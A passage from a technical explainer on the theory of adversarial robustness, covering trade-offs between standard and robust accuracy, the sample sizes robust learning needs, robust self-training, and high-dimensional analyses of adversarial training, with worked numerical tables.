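Suppose one strong feature has a mean of 2 and each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.2. The weak features together separate the classes exactly as well as the strong one.

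| ε | Robust weights (strong, each weak) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9, 0.1 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.8, 0 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.7, 0 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 69.0% |

The Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.8%. At ε = 0.1, the robust rule gives the weak features less weight but hardly differs from the Bayes classifier. From ε = 0.2 upward, it uses only the strong feature, as adversarial training did in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. This lowers standard accuracy by 2.1 points but raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 by 26.5 points.

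There is no trade-off if all the nonzero means have the same size and ε is smaller than that size, because soft-thresholding then reduces them equally and leaves the direction of w unchanged. The gap between standard and robust accuracy can still be very large. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with an l∞ budget of 6/√d. In the first, each of the d features has a mean of 6/√d. In the second, one feature has a mean of 6 and the rest have a mean of zero. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier errs on about one in a billion inputs in both problems. With 10,000 features, the budget is 0.06, which is enough to make the two classes identical in the first problem, so no classifier does better than guessing. In the second, the attacker barely lowers the accuracy. We therefore can't infer the best possible robust accuracy from high standard accuracy, because it depends on how the difference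 between the classes is spread over the features.

### The lowest possible robust error on real images

Bhagoji and colleagues' method also works without Gaussian distributions. If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and any classifier then gets at least one of them wrong. If we pair up as many such images as possible, using each image only once, the classifier must make at least one error per pair. For example, with 2,000 images in each class and 200 such pairs, it must misclassify at least 200 of the 4,000 images, a robust error of at least 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this bound if any classification rule is allowed. Optimal transport, the theory of how best to match one distribution to another, extends the argument from finite sets of images to continuous distributions.

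They applied the method to two classes each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class and an l2 attacker. As the attacker's budget grew, the error of adversarially trained networks under PGD rose further above the theoretical minimum, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Under l∞, the classes were so far apart that the bound gave little information.

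Most of the networks' robust error on these images was therefore not forced by overlap between the classes. However, the calculation covers only the sampled images and allows a rule that fits them perfectly, so on average it underestimates the minimum robust error for the full distribution. It also doesn't provide a way to learn a rule that reaches the minimum.

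## How many training examples robust accuracy needs

The formulas for Gaussian classes assume that we know the distribution. In practice, a learner has to estimate the weights from training examples, and it can need many more examples for good robust accuracy than for good standard accuracy. This happens even when the same classifier would be best on both measures if we knew the distribution.

### Errors that cancel in the score but not in the dual norm

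*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. The d features are independent within each class, each with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. The learner multiplies each training input x by its label y and averages the results to get the weight vector w. With a single example, w is yx.

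Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every feature has a mean of 1 or −1. A weight learned from one example is the true mean plus an error of about 5, so each weight is nearly useless on its own. But the errors have random signs and mostly cancel in the product w·θ, where the true means contribute 10,000 and the errors only about 500 in either direction. The errors also make the score noisier, but each class mean is still 3.9 standard deviations from the boundary, so standard accuracy is 99.996%.

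An l∞ attacker removes ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and absolute values cannot cancel. The average weight has a size of 4.07 instead of 1, which cuts the flipping distance of the class means from 1 to about 0.25. More examples shrink the errors:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 99.996% | 47% | below 0.01% |
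| 2 | 2.93 | almost 100% | 93% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.15 | almost 100% | 99.97% | 29% |
| 8 | 1.63 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 16 | 1.30 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.999% |

These values are for a typical training set, and those in the middle of the range can vary by several points from one training set to another. Since all the means have the same size and all the variances are equal, the Bayes classifier is also the robust Bayes classifier here. The gap in the table therefore comes entirely from a shortage of training data.

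The same calculation gives the number of examples needed. With n examples, the error in each weight is about σ/√n. When this error is well above 1, the weights average about 0.8σ/√n in size, so the attacker removes about 0.8εσd/√n from an average margin of d. A typical input is still classified correctly under attack only if n is above 0.64ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), and at that value the required n is proportional to ε²√d.

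They prove that one example is then enough, with high probability, for a standard error of at most 1%, and also for a robust error of at most 1% if ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4). For larger ε, up to ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for that robust error. With 100 times as many features, robust accuracy may require ten times as many examples, while standard accuracy still requires only one.

### No learning algorithm avoids the requirement

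Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning algorithm can do much better than averaging, even though averaging is crude. They draw each entry of θ from a standard normal distribution and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, whether or not its classifiers are linear.

The proof uses the posterior distribution of θ after n examples, which is Gaussian with some mean z. Given those examples, a new input with label y = ±1 is therefore Gaussian with mean yz and the same spread for both classes. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract yz from every input. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can do better on average than guessing.

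With few examples, z is small because the evidence is weak. Its entries have typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is about √(2 ln d) times as big. The attack therefore works while n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d), which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from. The attacker needs the training examples but not the classifier, and uses a single perturbation for each class.

The upper and lower bounds grow at nearly the same rate, but they can be far apart. For a million features, σ² = 250 and ε = 0.5, the lower bound on robust error is 49% with two training examples but only 0.6% with three. Averaging needs nearly 50 examples before a typical input withstands the attack.

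The lower bound also assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance. Schmidt and colleagues accept that fewer examples might be enough if the algorithm has built-in knowledge of images or if real images are less noisy than the model's data.

### Features that are always 1 or −1

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the choice of classifier can matter as much as the amount of data. Each class has a pattern of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the two classes' patterns are opposites. Each feature of an input independently matches the pattern of the input's class with probability ½ + τ. Again, one example is enough for high standard accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

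For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each feature matches the pattern 60% of the time. A linear classifier whose weights come from one example has a standard accuracy of 99.998%. Its average margin is 400 and the l1 norm of its weights is 10,000, so its average flipping distance is 0.04. Perfect weights would raise this distance to 2τ = 0.2, the maximum for any linear classifier. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small robust error when ε is above 3τ. For smaller ε, an algorithm that learns linear classifiers needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to make the robust error small. If ε is comparable to τ, and τ is of order d^(−1/4), this bound is of order √d/log d, as in the Gaussian model.

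A nonlinear first step removes the need for extra training examples. If the classifier replaces each feature with its sign before applying the weights, a perturbation smaller than 1 has no effect, because every feature is a full unit from the threshold at 0. The weights learned from one example then have a robust accuracy of 99.998% at every ε below 1. In the earlier example with rounding, a feature of 0.6 was close enough to the threshold for a small change to push it across. Gaussian features can also fall close to any threshold.

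Schmidt and colleagues tested thresholding on MNIST because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. They replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds, and the network needed far fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under PGD attacks. At ε = 0.1, the thresholds alone brought the network close to the best robustness then published. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

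They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under PGD attack did. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all of its attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that a better algorithm would need as much data.

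### Classes that a linear rule can separate robustly

Gaussian classes always overlap a little. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) instead assumes that some linear classifier has no robust error at a budget of r. Its results cover every lp attacker with p above 1, including l∞.

Let ρ be the ratio of the data's diameter to the distance from the best boundary to the nearest input, both in the l2 norm. With n training examples, the hard-margin SVM has an expected standard error of at most a constant times ρ²/n, regardless of the number of features d. For robust error, every algorithm for learning linear classifiers provably has an expected error of at least a constant times d/n on some data set of this kind.

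In the hard data sets, the classes are just far enough apart to allow a perfectly robust boundary, and only one boundary achieves it. The learner has to see examples near the edge of each class to find this boundary, and the number of such examples it needs grows with d. Many other boundaries separate the classes, and any of them gives perfect standard accuracy. The theorem requires ρ to be above 20, which makes ρ² greater than 400, so the two bounds differ substantially only when there are many more than 400 features.

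If the classes are farther apart, robust error can also fall in proportion to 1/n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron, an algorithm that processes training examples one at a time and adds yx to the weights after each mistake. Their version first finds the worst perturbed input z and adds yz if the classifier gets it wrong. Against an l∞ attacker, this update adds yx and moves every nonzero weight toward zero by r, which discourages the many small errors that inflate the l1 norm.

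The expected robust error is at most a constant times ρ_r²/n, where ρ_r is defined like ρ but with each input expanded to the whole region the attacker can reach. The number of features, d, does not appear explicitly in this bound, but it can affect ρ_r because an l∞ region of radius r has an l2 diameter of 2r√d. The bound therefore stays small only if the gap between the expanded classes also grows with √d.

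The earlier Gaussian results do not imply this separation between d/n and 1/n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate Dan and colleagues' bounds in terms of excess error, the amount by which a learned classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error. Both excess errors shrink like d/n, multiplied by the lowest possible robust error in one case and the lowest possible standard error in the other. The difference between them therefore depends on attacks raising the lowest possible error, which on the separated data is zero with or without attacks.

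### Guarantees for whole families of classifiers

Other bounds limit how much worse any classifier in a family might do on new data than on the training data. A common measure of a family's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is d + 1 with or without an attacker, so it does not explain why robust learning should need more data.

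Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use Rademacher complexity, which takes the size of the weights into account. It is, roughly, how well a family of classifiers can match random labels on a given set of inputs. They prove that an l∞ attack never lowers this complexity for linear classifiers, and that under the attack it grows with the number of features unless the l1 norm of w is limited.

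The reason is again the term ε‖w‖₁. If the l2 norm of w is at most W, the l1 norm can still be as large as W√d, so the attacker may remove up to εW√d from the margin. Limiting the l1 norm to W instead caps this loss at εW, regardless of the number of features. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, an l1 penalty narrowed the gap between performance under attack on training data and on new data. However, their lower bound applies to the complexity of the whole family of classifiers, and the one that training selects may do much better. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, one example is enough for standard accuracy, but a standard margin-based bound would require more as d grows.

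With almost no assumptions about the distribution, the attack need not slow learning in the worst case. Dohmatob constructs a linear classifier whose robust error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most the order of √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, which is also the worst-case rate for ordinary classification. The method minimises a smoothed count of the training inputs whose flipping distance is below ε, and reduces the smoothing as n grows. The smoothed count is not convex, so an optimiser may not reach its minimum. Dohmatob cites a proof that no convex loss leads to the lowest robust error for every distribution, so training with the logistic or hinge loss may not produce the most robust linear classifier even with unlimited data.

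### More data can move the two kinds of training apart

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can widen the gap in standard accuracy between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one, rather than close it. They compare the two classifiers' losses on unaltered inputs, so this gap is different from the one between a single classifier's standard and robust accuracy.

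Their Gaussian model uses the negative margin as the loss and caps the size of each weight, because the loss could otherwise fall without limit. Let u be the training average of yx for one feature. Ordinary training gives the feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of u. Adversarial training does the same if |u| is above ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. For a single feature with class means of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 2 and a maximum weight of 1, the average margins on unaltered test inputs are:

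| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.9, the distance between adversarial and ordinary training grows from 0.03 with one example to 0.38 with 16, then shrinks to 0.16 with 400. Adversarial training needs far more data because it depends on establishing that the feature's mean is above 0.9, rather than just above 0. At ε = 1.2, the distance keeps growing as examples are added. The attacker can now reverse the feature's mean, so the most robust weight is zero. With few examples, a learner often overestimates the mean and keeps the feature. More data correct this error, which improves robustness but reduces the margin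 on unaltered inputs.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) describe three regimes for the standard loss of the adversarially trained classifier. More data reduce the loss when ε is small, and eventually increase it when ε is above the feature means. In the middle regime, where ε is slightly below the means, they claim the loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added. However, the proofs in both papers rely on a formula that reverses a weight's sign when |u| is below ε, where the correct weight is zero. Correcting the formula halves the distance between the classifiers in Chen and colleagues' result but does not change its pattern. The correction also removes Min and colleagues' middle regime from this model, as the steady rise in the column for ε = 0.9 illustrates.

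A middle regime does appear in their simulations, which use actual classification errors instead of the formula. With one feature, class means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard classification error of a robustly trained threshold first rose and then fell with more training data for ε between 0.7 and 1. For an SVM with two such features, the test loss already rose with more data at ε = 0.7.

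A second model in the same paper makes the harm easy to trace. Inputs lie at N positions along a line, at height μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, and the boundary can have a different height at each position. If ε is above 2μ, protecting a training example at height μ requires the boundary at that position to drop below −μ, which misclassifies the other class there. At positions without training examples, the boundary stays at zero and causes no errors. The standard error is therefore half the share of positions that the training set covers. With 100 positions, it is 0.5% after one example and about 32% after 100.

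In the 2021 version of their paper, Min and colleagues note that perturbations rarely exceed the signal in practice. That is reasonable for the strongest features, but a budget that exceeds only the weak features' means still affects those features' weights, as it did for the weakly correlated pixels in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment with 5s and 7s.

### What unlabelled examples can supply

Much of the extra data does not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into one part for accuracy and one for stability. The stability part measures how often a permitted perturbation changes the prediction, so estimating it requires no labels. They show that in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, robust learning is almost as easy as standard learning given enough unlabelled data.

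In the case with 10,000 features, one labelled example gives a classifier that is 99.996% accurate on unaltered inputs but almost never correct under attack at ε = 0.5. If this classifier labels 15 further inputs, all 15 labels are almost certainly right. Averaging all 16 examples then gives a robust accuracy of 99.999%, the same as if a person had labelled every one. Carmon and colleagues and Najafi and colleagues developed this approach, known as robust self-training, in 2019.

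The method depends on the first classifier being accurate, since the second would otherwise learn its mistakes. The unlabelled inputs must also come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Zhai and colleagues' own training method, which uses unlabelled images to improve stability, raised robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

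## Adversarial training with about as many parameters as examples

Sample-size bounds give a rough estimate of how many examples are needed for robust accuracy, but not the error a model will have with a given number of examples. For Gaussian data, researchers can calculate the exact error when the number of examples n and features d grow large at a fixed ratio n/d. A linear model has one weight per feature, so n/d near 1 means about as many parameters as examples. In this setting, adversarial training may improve both standard and robust accuracy, change neither, or leave a model less robust than ordinary training would.

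### What the robust error depends on

Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of w₀·x for some true weights w₀. The inputs then form a single cloud that the true boundary cuts in half, so many of them lie close to it. A trained classifier with weights w and no bias errs when w·x and w₀·x have different signs. Both scores are Gaussian, so the share of errors depends only on the angle between w and w₀. Let c be the cosine of that angle. The attacker can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖*, and the score's standard deviation is ‖w‖₂, so the largest shift in standard deviations is

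s = ε‖w‖*/‖w‖₂

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, derive both parts of the robust error. Without label noise, they are

standard error = arccos(c)/π
boundary error = 2 ∫₀ˢ φ(t) Φ(ct/√(1 − c²)) dt

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The integral covers the inputs whose scores the attacker can bring to zero, and counts those that the classifier gets right before the attack. However many weights the model has, training affects its robust error only through c and s. For s = 0.5, the formulas give:

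| c | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 54.6% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 28.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

For a fixed s, the robust error always falls as c grows, because the standard error falls faster than the boundary error rises. The boundary error rises because better alignment makes the classifier get more of the inputs near the boundary right, and the attacker can then flip them. Tanner and colleagues describe these opposite changes as a conflict between the two errors. A trade-off can arise only if s also depends on the direction of w.

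Against an l2 attacker, s equals ε for every w, so the true weights minimize both standard and robust error. Their robust error is still 38.3% at ε = 0.5, and the gap between the two errors is large even though there is no trade-off between them. In this setting, adversarial training helps little when data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that, with only one kind of feature, changing the training budget alters either error by at most a constant times d/n when n/d is large.

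Solving a small system of equations gives c and s without training a model. The equations depend on n/d, the training budget, the loss and the penalty on the weights. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed well with the results.

### The exact trade-off in linear regression

In regression, there is a trade-off even when all features are alike, because the length of the weights affects the output. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, take outputs equal to w₀·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and an l2 attacker. If S² is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs, then

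S² = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖₂²
squared error under attack = S² + 1.6ε‖w‖₂S + ε²‖w‖₂²

The second line is the average of the expanded squared loss from earlier, with the same factor of 0.8 for Gaussian errors.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, every optimal compromise between the two errors is a shortened copy of the true weights, w = aw₀. For σ = 1, ‖w₀‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this gives:

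| a | Squared error, unaltered inputs | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shortening the weights by a fifth raises the ordinary error by 4% and lowers the error under attack by almost 10%. Once further shortening takes a below 0.52, both errors rise. In classification, the same shortening would not change any predictions.

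With limited data, the weight vector also fits noise, which makes it longer and lets an attacker cause more error. If n = 2d, ordinary least squares has a squared error of 2 on unaltered inputs and 4.10 under attack, twice the values for the true weights. If n = 10d, the errors are 1.11 and 2.28. For adversarial training, Javanmard and colleagues find the length of w and its distance from w₀ by solving an optimisation problem that has five variables however large d is.

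For a fixed test budget, each training budget gives a pair of standard and robust errors, and these pairs form a curve. The curve approaches the Pareto frontier as the ratio of examples to parameters, n/d, grows. In the limit, every point on the frontier corresponds to some training budget. The best training budget may differ from the test budget.

The amount of data also determines whether adversarial training raises the ordinary error. When there are fewer examples than parameters (n < d), training with a small or moderate perturbation budget lowers the ordinary error, because shrinking the weights removes some of the fitted noise. This benefit fades as n/d rises above 1. At n = 10d, the ordinary error barely changes as the budget first increases, then climbs.

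In least squares, the ordinary error peaks near d = n, where the model has just enough weights to fit every training output, including the noise. The error falls again as more features are added, a pattern called double descent. Adversarial training moves the peak to larger d/n as ε grows, probably because Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold for an exact fit usually rises with the number of features. At larger ε, an exact fit therefore becomes optimal only with more features.

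Other researchers have applied this kind of analysis to classification. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyzed two Gaussian classes using the same main proof tool, an inequality for Gaussian processes. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis studied l2 attacks on data whose features can vary by different amounts, and compared the error of adversarial training with the lowest possible error. Tanner and colleagues extended this work to attackers who can change some features more than others.

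### Which directions a classifier can defend for free

Protecting a feature costs accuracy only if the feature helps to determine the label. Suppose the label is the sign of 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and a third feature, x₃, is irrelevant. If the attacker can change only x₃, any weight on x₃ is an accident of the training sample. Removing that weight makes the attack harmless and brings w closer to the true weights. If the attacker can instead change only x₂, by up to 0.5, the classifier has to choose:

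| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 (true weights) | 0% | 23.6% |
| 0.954, 0.3 | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| 1, 0 | 20.5% | 20.5% |

Halving the weight on x₂ improves robustness, but dropping x₂ goes too far.

Tanner and colleagues found both patterns in high dimensions. When the attack concentrated on directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training budget removed the boundary error, so the robust error equalled the standard error. When the attack concentrated on the direction of the true weights, the robust error was lowest at one training budget, which a practitioner would have to find by cross-validation.

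They also studied two groups of features that were equally useful but not equally robust. With plentiful data, shifting protection towards the fragile group raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error. The sum of the two could rise or fall, but they show that some such shift lowers it when the test attack is weak enough. Protecting all features equally also worked well, because an equal change does more damage to the fragile features and training responds most strongly to that damage. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

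### Penalising the dual norm

Since s is proportional to the dual norm of w, penalising that norm directly is a natural way to improve robustness. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) add a penalty λ(|w₁|^r + … + |w_d|^r) to the adversarial training loss. The exponent r = 2 gives the ridge penalty, and r = 1 gives the l1 norm, the dual norm for an l∞ attacker. They tuned λ separately for each exponent, so the comparison is between types of penalty rather than strengths.

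Against l∞ attacks, the l1 penalty gave a lower robust error than the ridge penalty when examples were few and the attack size ε was large. Without an attack, the ridge penalty was expected to do better because the data are Gaussian. With as many examples as parameters (n = d), the best exponent for the penalty norm moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε grew, so an exponent between them worked best for moderate attacks. When attackers could change some directions more than others, penalizing the matching dual norm again gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε.

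With very little data, the advantage comes from the boundary error, which approaches zero with n/d only when r = 1. A random weight vector with no zero entries typically has an l1 norm of about 0.8√d times its l2 norm, so by the formula for s, an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2/√d achieves s = 0.16. If the classifier has learned almost nothing, c is near 0 and the robust error is about 56%. An l1 penalty that concentrates the weight on a few features reduces this error to about 50%. The benefit at this extreme is therefore about six percentage points, and both classifiers perform about as well as guessing or worse.

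### When correct extra data raise the ordinary error

Adversarial training can raise the ordinary error even if the true weights are perfectly accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this for linear regression without noise in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The learner has fewer examples than features and picks the shortest weight vector that fits the examples exactly. It then adds perturbed inputs with their correct outputs and fits those exactly too.

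Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this example exactly is (0, 0, 1), which gets the first weight wrong. Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, so the shortest exact fit becomes (½, ½, 1). The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second is now wrong. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in the test data, the new fit has a higher test error than the old one.

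In general, an additional correct example reduces the error in some directions but can increase it in others. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correct examples cannot raise the ordinary error if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the training inputs span the whole space. A single extra input is also safe if it lies along a principal axis of the data. Otherwise, the minimum-norm fit may be the wrong choice, because the norm counts all weights equally, whereas the effect of a weight's error on the test error depends on how much its feature varies.

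Their remedy is a version of robust self-training, which again starts from an ordinary fit to the labelled data. Among the weight vectors that fit these data and give the same output under every permitted perturbation, the learner picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's. The unlabelled inputs reveal which features vary most, so the learner avoids putting unnecessary weight on them. In the example, with x₁ of variance 1, the squared errors are:

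| Method | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Error if x₂ has variance 1 | Error if x₂ has variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input only | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra input added | ½, ½ | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training, variance 1 | ½, ½ | 0.5 | – |
| Robust self-training, variance 10 | 0.91, 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

With unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training provably never has a higher ordinary error than the first model, and its robust error equals its ordinary error.

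Neural networks follow this theory only in part. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, ordinary training gave 95.2% standard accuracy and 0.8% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87.3% and 45.8%. Adding robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images gave 91.8% and 58.5%, which recovered a little over half of the lost standard accuracy. The drop in standard accuracy from plain adversarial training also shrank as the number of labelled images grew, as expected if a shortage of data caused part of it. Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* extends the theory of such two-stage methods from linear regression to two-layer networks.

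### When fitting noiseless data perfectly hurts

Statisticians usually avoid fitting training data exactly because the model would also fit the noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that an exact fit can reduce robustness even when every training output is correct.

Their regression model has Gaussian inputs and more features than examples. The attacker has an l2 budget but can move inputs only at right angles to the true weights w₀, so the correct output never changes. The attack therefore affects the prediction only through stray weight, the part of w that is perpendicular to w₀. Let A² be the squared error in the part of w along w₀, and B² the squared length of the stray part. The ordinary squared error is A² + B², and the error under attack is

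A² + (1 + ε²)B² + 1.6εB√(A² + B²)

The attack makes stray weight more costly without directly penalising errors along w₀. A ridge penalty shrinks all of w, which lowers B² and raises A². For d = 4n, ε = 0.4 and true weights of length 1, their formulas give:

| Ridge penalty | A² | B² | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 (exact fit) | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
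| 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 with or without the attack, so the exact fit does slightly worse under attack than this model. The ridge penalty improves robustness here even though it raises the ordinary error. The improvement is modest because there are four times as many features as examples, which leaves most of w₀ unknown.

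Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression against l∞ attacks on data with eight times as many features as examples, where only one feature determined the label. With ε = 0.1, both the standard and the robust error rose as they weakened the ridge penalty well past the point where the classifier resisted every attack on the training set. Running gradient descent for too long had the same effect. Label noise cannot fully explain this robust overfitting, because it also occurred when the training attacks could not cross the true boundary.

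Their explanation, supported by simulations but not proved, is that training without a penalty eventually maximises the smallest worst-case margin. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so raising every example's margin requires adding weight to many irrelevant features. This increases ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ and therefore the damage an l∞ attacker can do. A strong ridge penalty keeps the weights small enough that the logistic loss is almost linear, so training mainly raises the average worst-case margin, which favours weights concentrated on fewer features.

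The remedy is a ridge penalty or early stopping. Flipping some of the training labels also made the unpenalised classifier more robust, because it made a perfect fit impossible. A tuned ridge penalty still did better, and Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding false labels. These results concern particular exact fits, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that such results do not rule out other exact fits that are more robust.

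### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few training examples, adversarial training can make a classifier easier to fool with the same attack it was trained against. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for what they call directed attacks, which directly weaken the evidence for the true class. For example, a patch covering part of an object removes useful information without changing what the object is.

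In their model, the first feature is h for class +1 and −h for class −1, and the other d − 1 features are pure noise, here with variance 1. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than h. A classifier that uses only this feature never errs, with or without the attack. The learner has fewer than d − 1 examples and fits a hard-margin SVM to inputs that an attacker with budget ε_train has perturbed.

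Having so many noise features lets the learner separate the few training examples by chance. On its own, the best combination of noise features gives every training example a margin of about √(d/n). The first feature gives a margin of h in ordinary training but only h − ε_train under attack. The SVM weights the two sources in proportion to these margins, so adversarial training moves weight from the signal to the noise. The resulting error under a test attack of size ε_test is about

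robust error = Φ(−(h − ε_train)(h − ε_test)/√(d/n))

For d = 1,000, n = 50, h = 6 and ε_test = 4.5, the errors are approximately:

| Training budget | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 15.7% |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 30.7% |

Training at exactly the test budget raises the robust error from 2.2% to 30.7%. The attack moves the classifier's score less than before, but the score now contains so little signal that noise and a small shift often cause an error. With 500 examples instead of 50, the formula gives a robust error of 5.6% for the same adversarial training, which is still worse than ordinary training.

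Clarysse and colleagues found similar harm in neural networks. In one task, the networks had to tell water birds from land birds when an attacker could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. The same reversal occurred with motion blur, and with black 2 × 2 masks on CIFAR-10. On the bird images, adversarial training made predictions slightly less sensitive to the attack, but it raised the standard error by a larger amount.

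More training examples were the most effective remedy. Without them, a weaker training attack, or none at all, can give better robust accuracy. On small samples, searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the results worse. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, where the training attack is too weak. Early stopping did not remove the harm from adversarial training. Clarysse and colleagues suspect that the usual ways to ease the trade-off, including robust self-training, may not help either, because a directed attack weakens every informative feature. They leave this for future experiments.

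## Perturbations that leave the true label unchanged

The usual robust error counts some perturbations as successful attacks even though they change the correct answer. When the inputs formed a single Gaussian cloud, a classifier with exactly the true weights made no errors on unaltered inputs, yet its robust error against an l2 attacker with ε = 0.5 was 38.3%. This part of the gap is not a failure of the model, because every counted error came from an input that the attacker had moved to or across the true boundary, where the prediction should change.

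### When the right answer moves with the input

Suppose the true label is the sign of the first of two features, so the true weights are w₀ = (1, 0), and training produces w = (0.8, 0.6) with no bias. The input (0.1, 0.5) has label +1 and a score of 0.38, so the classifier is correct. An l2 attacker with ε = 0.45 can move the input to (−0.26, 0.23), where the score is −0.07 and the prediction is −1. The first feature is now negative, so −1 is the correct label, but the robust error still counts the prediction as a mistake.

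Attacks can also change the true label of a photograph. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They ran a small study in which people looked at attacked images that had fooled the network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original labels. If so, roughly 10 of the 26 points of measured robust error come from images whose true label has changed. The share probably depends on the network, since earlier work found that attacks computed on robust networks fool people more easily.

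### Attacks that keep the true score

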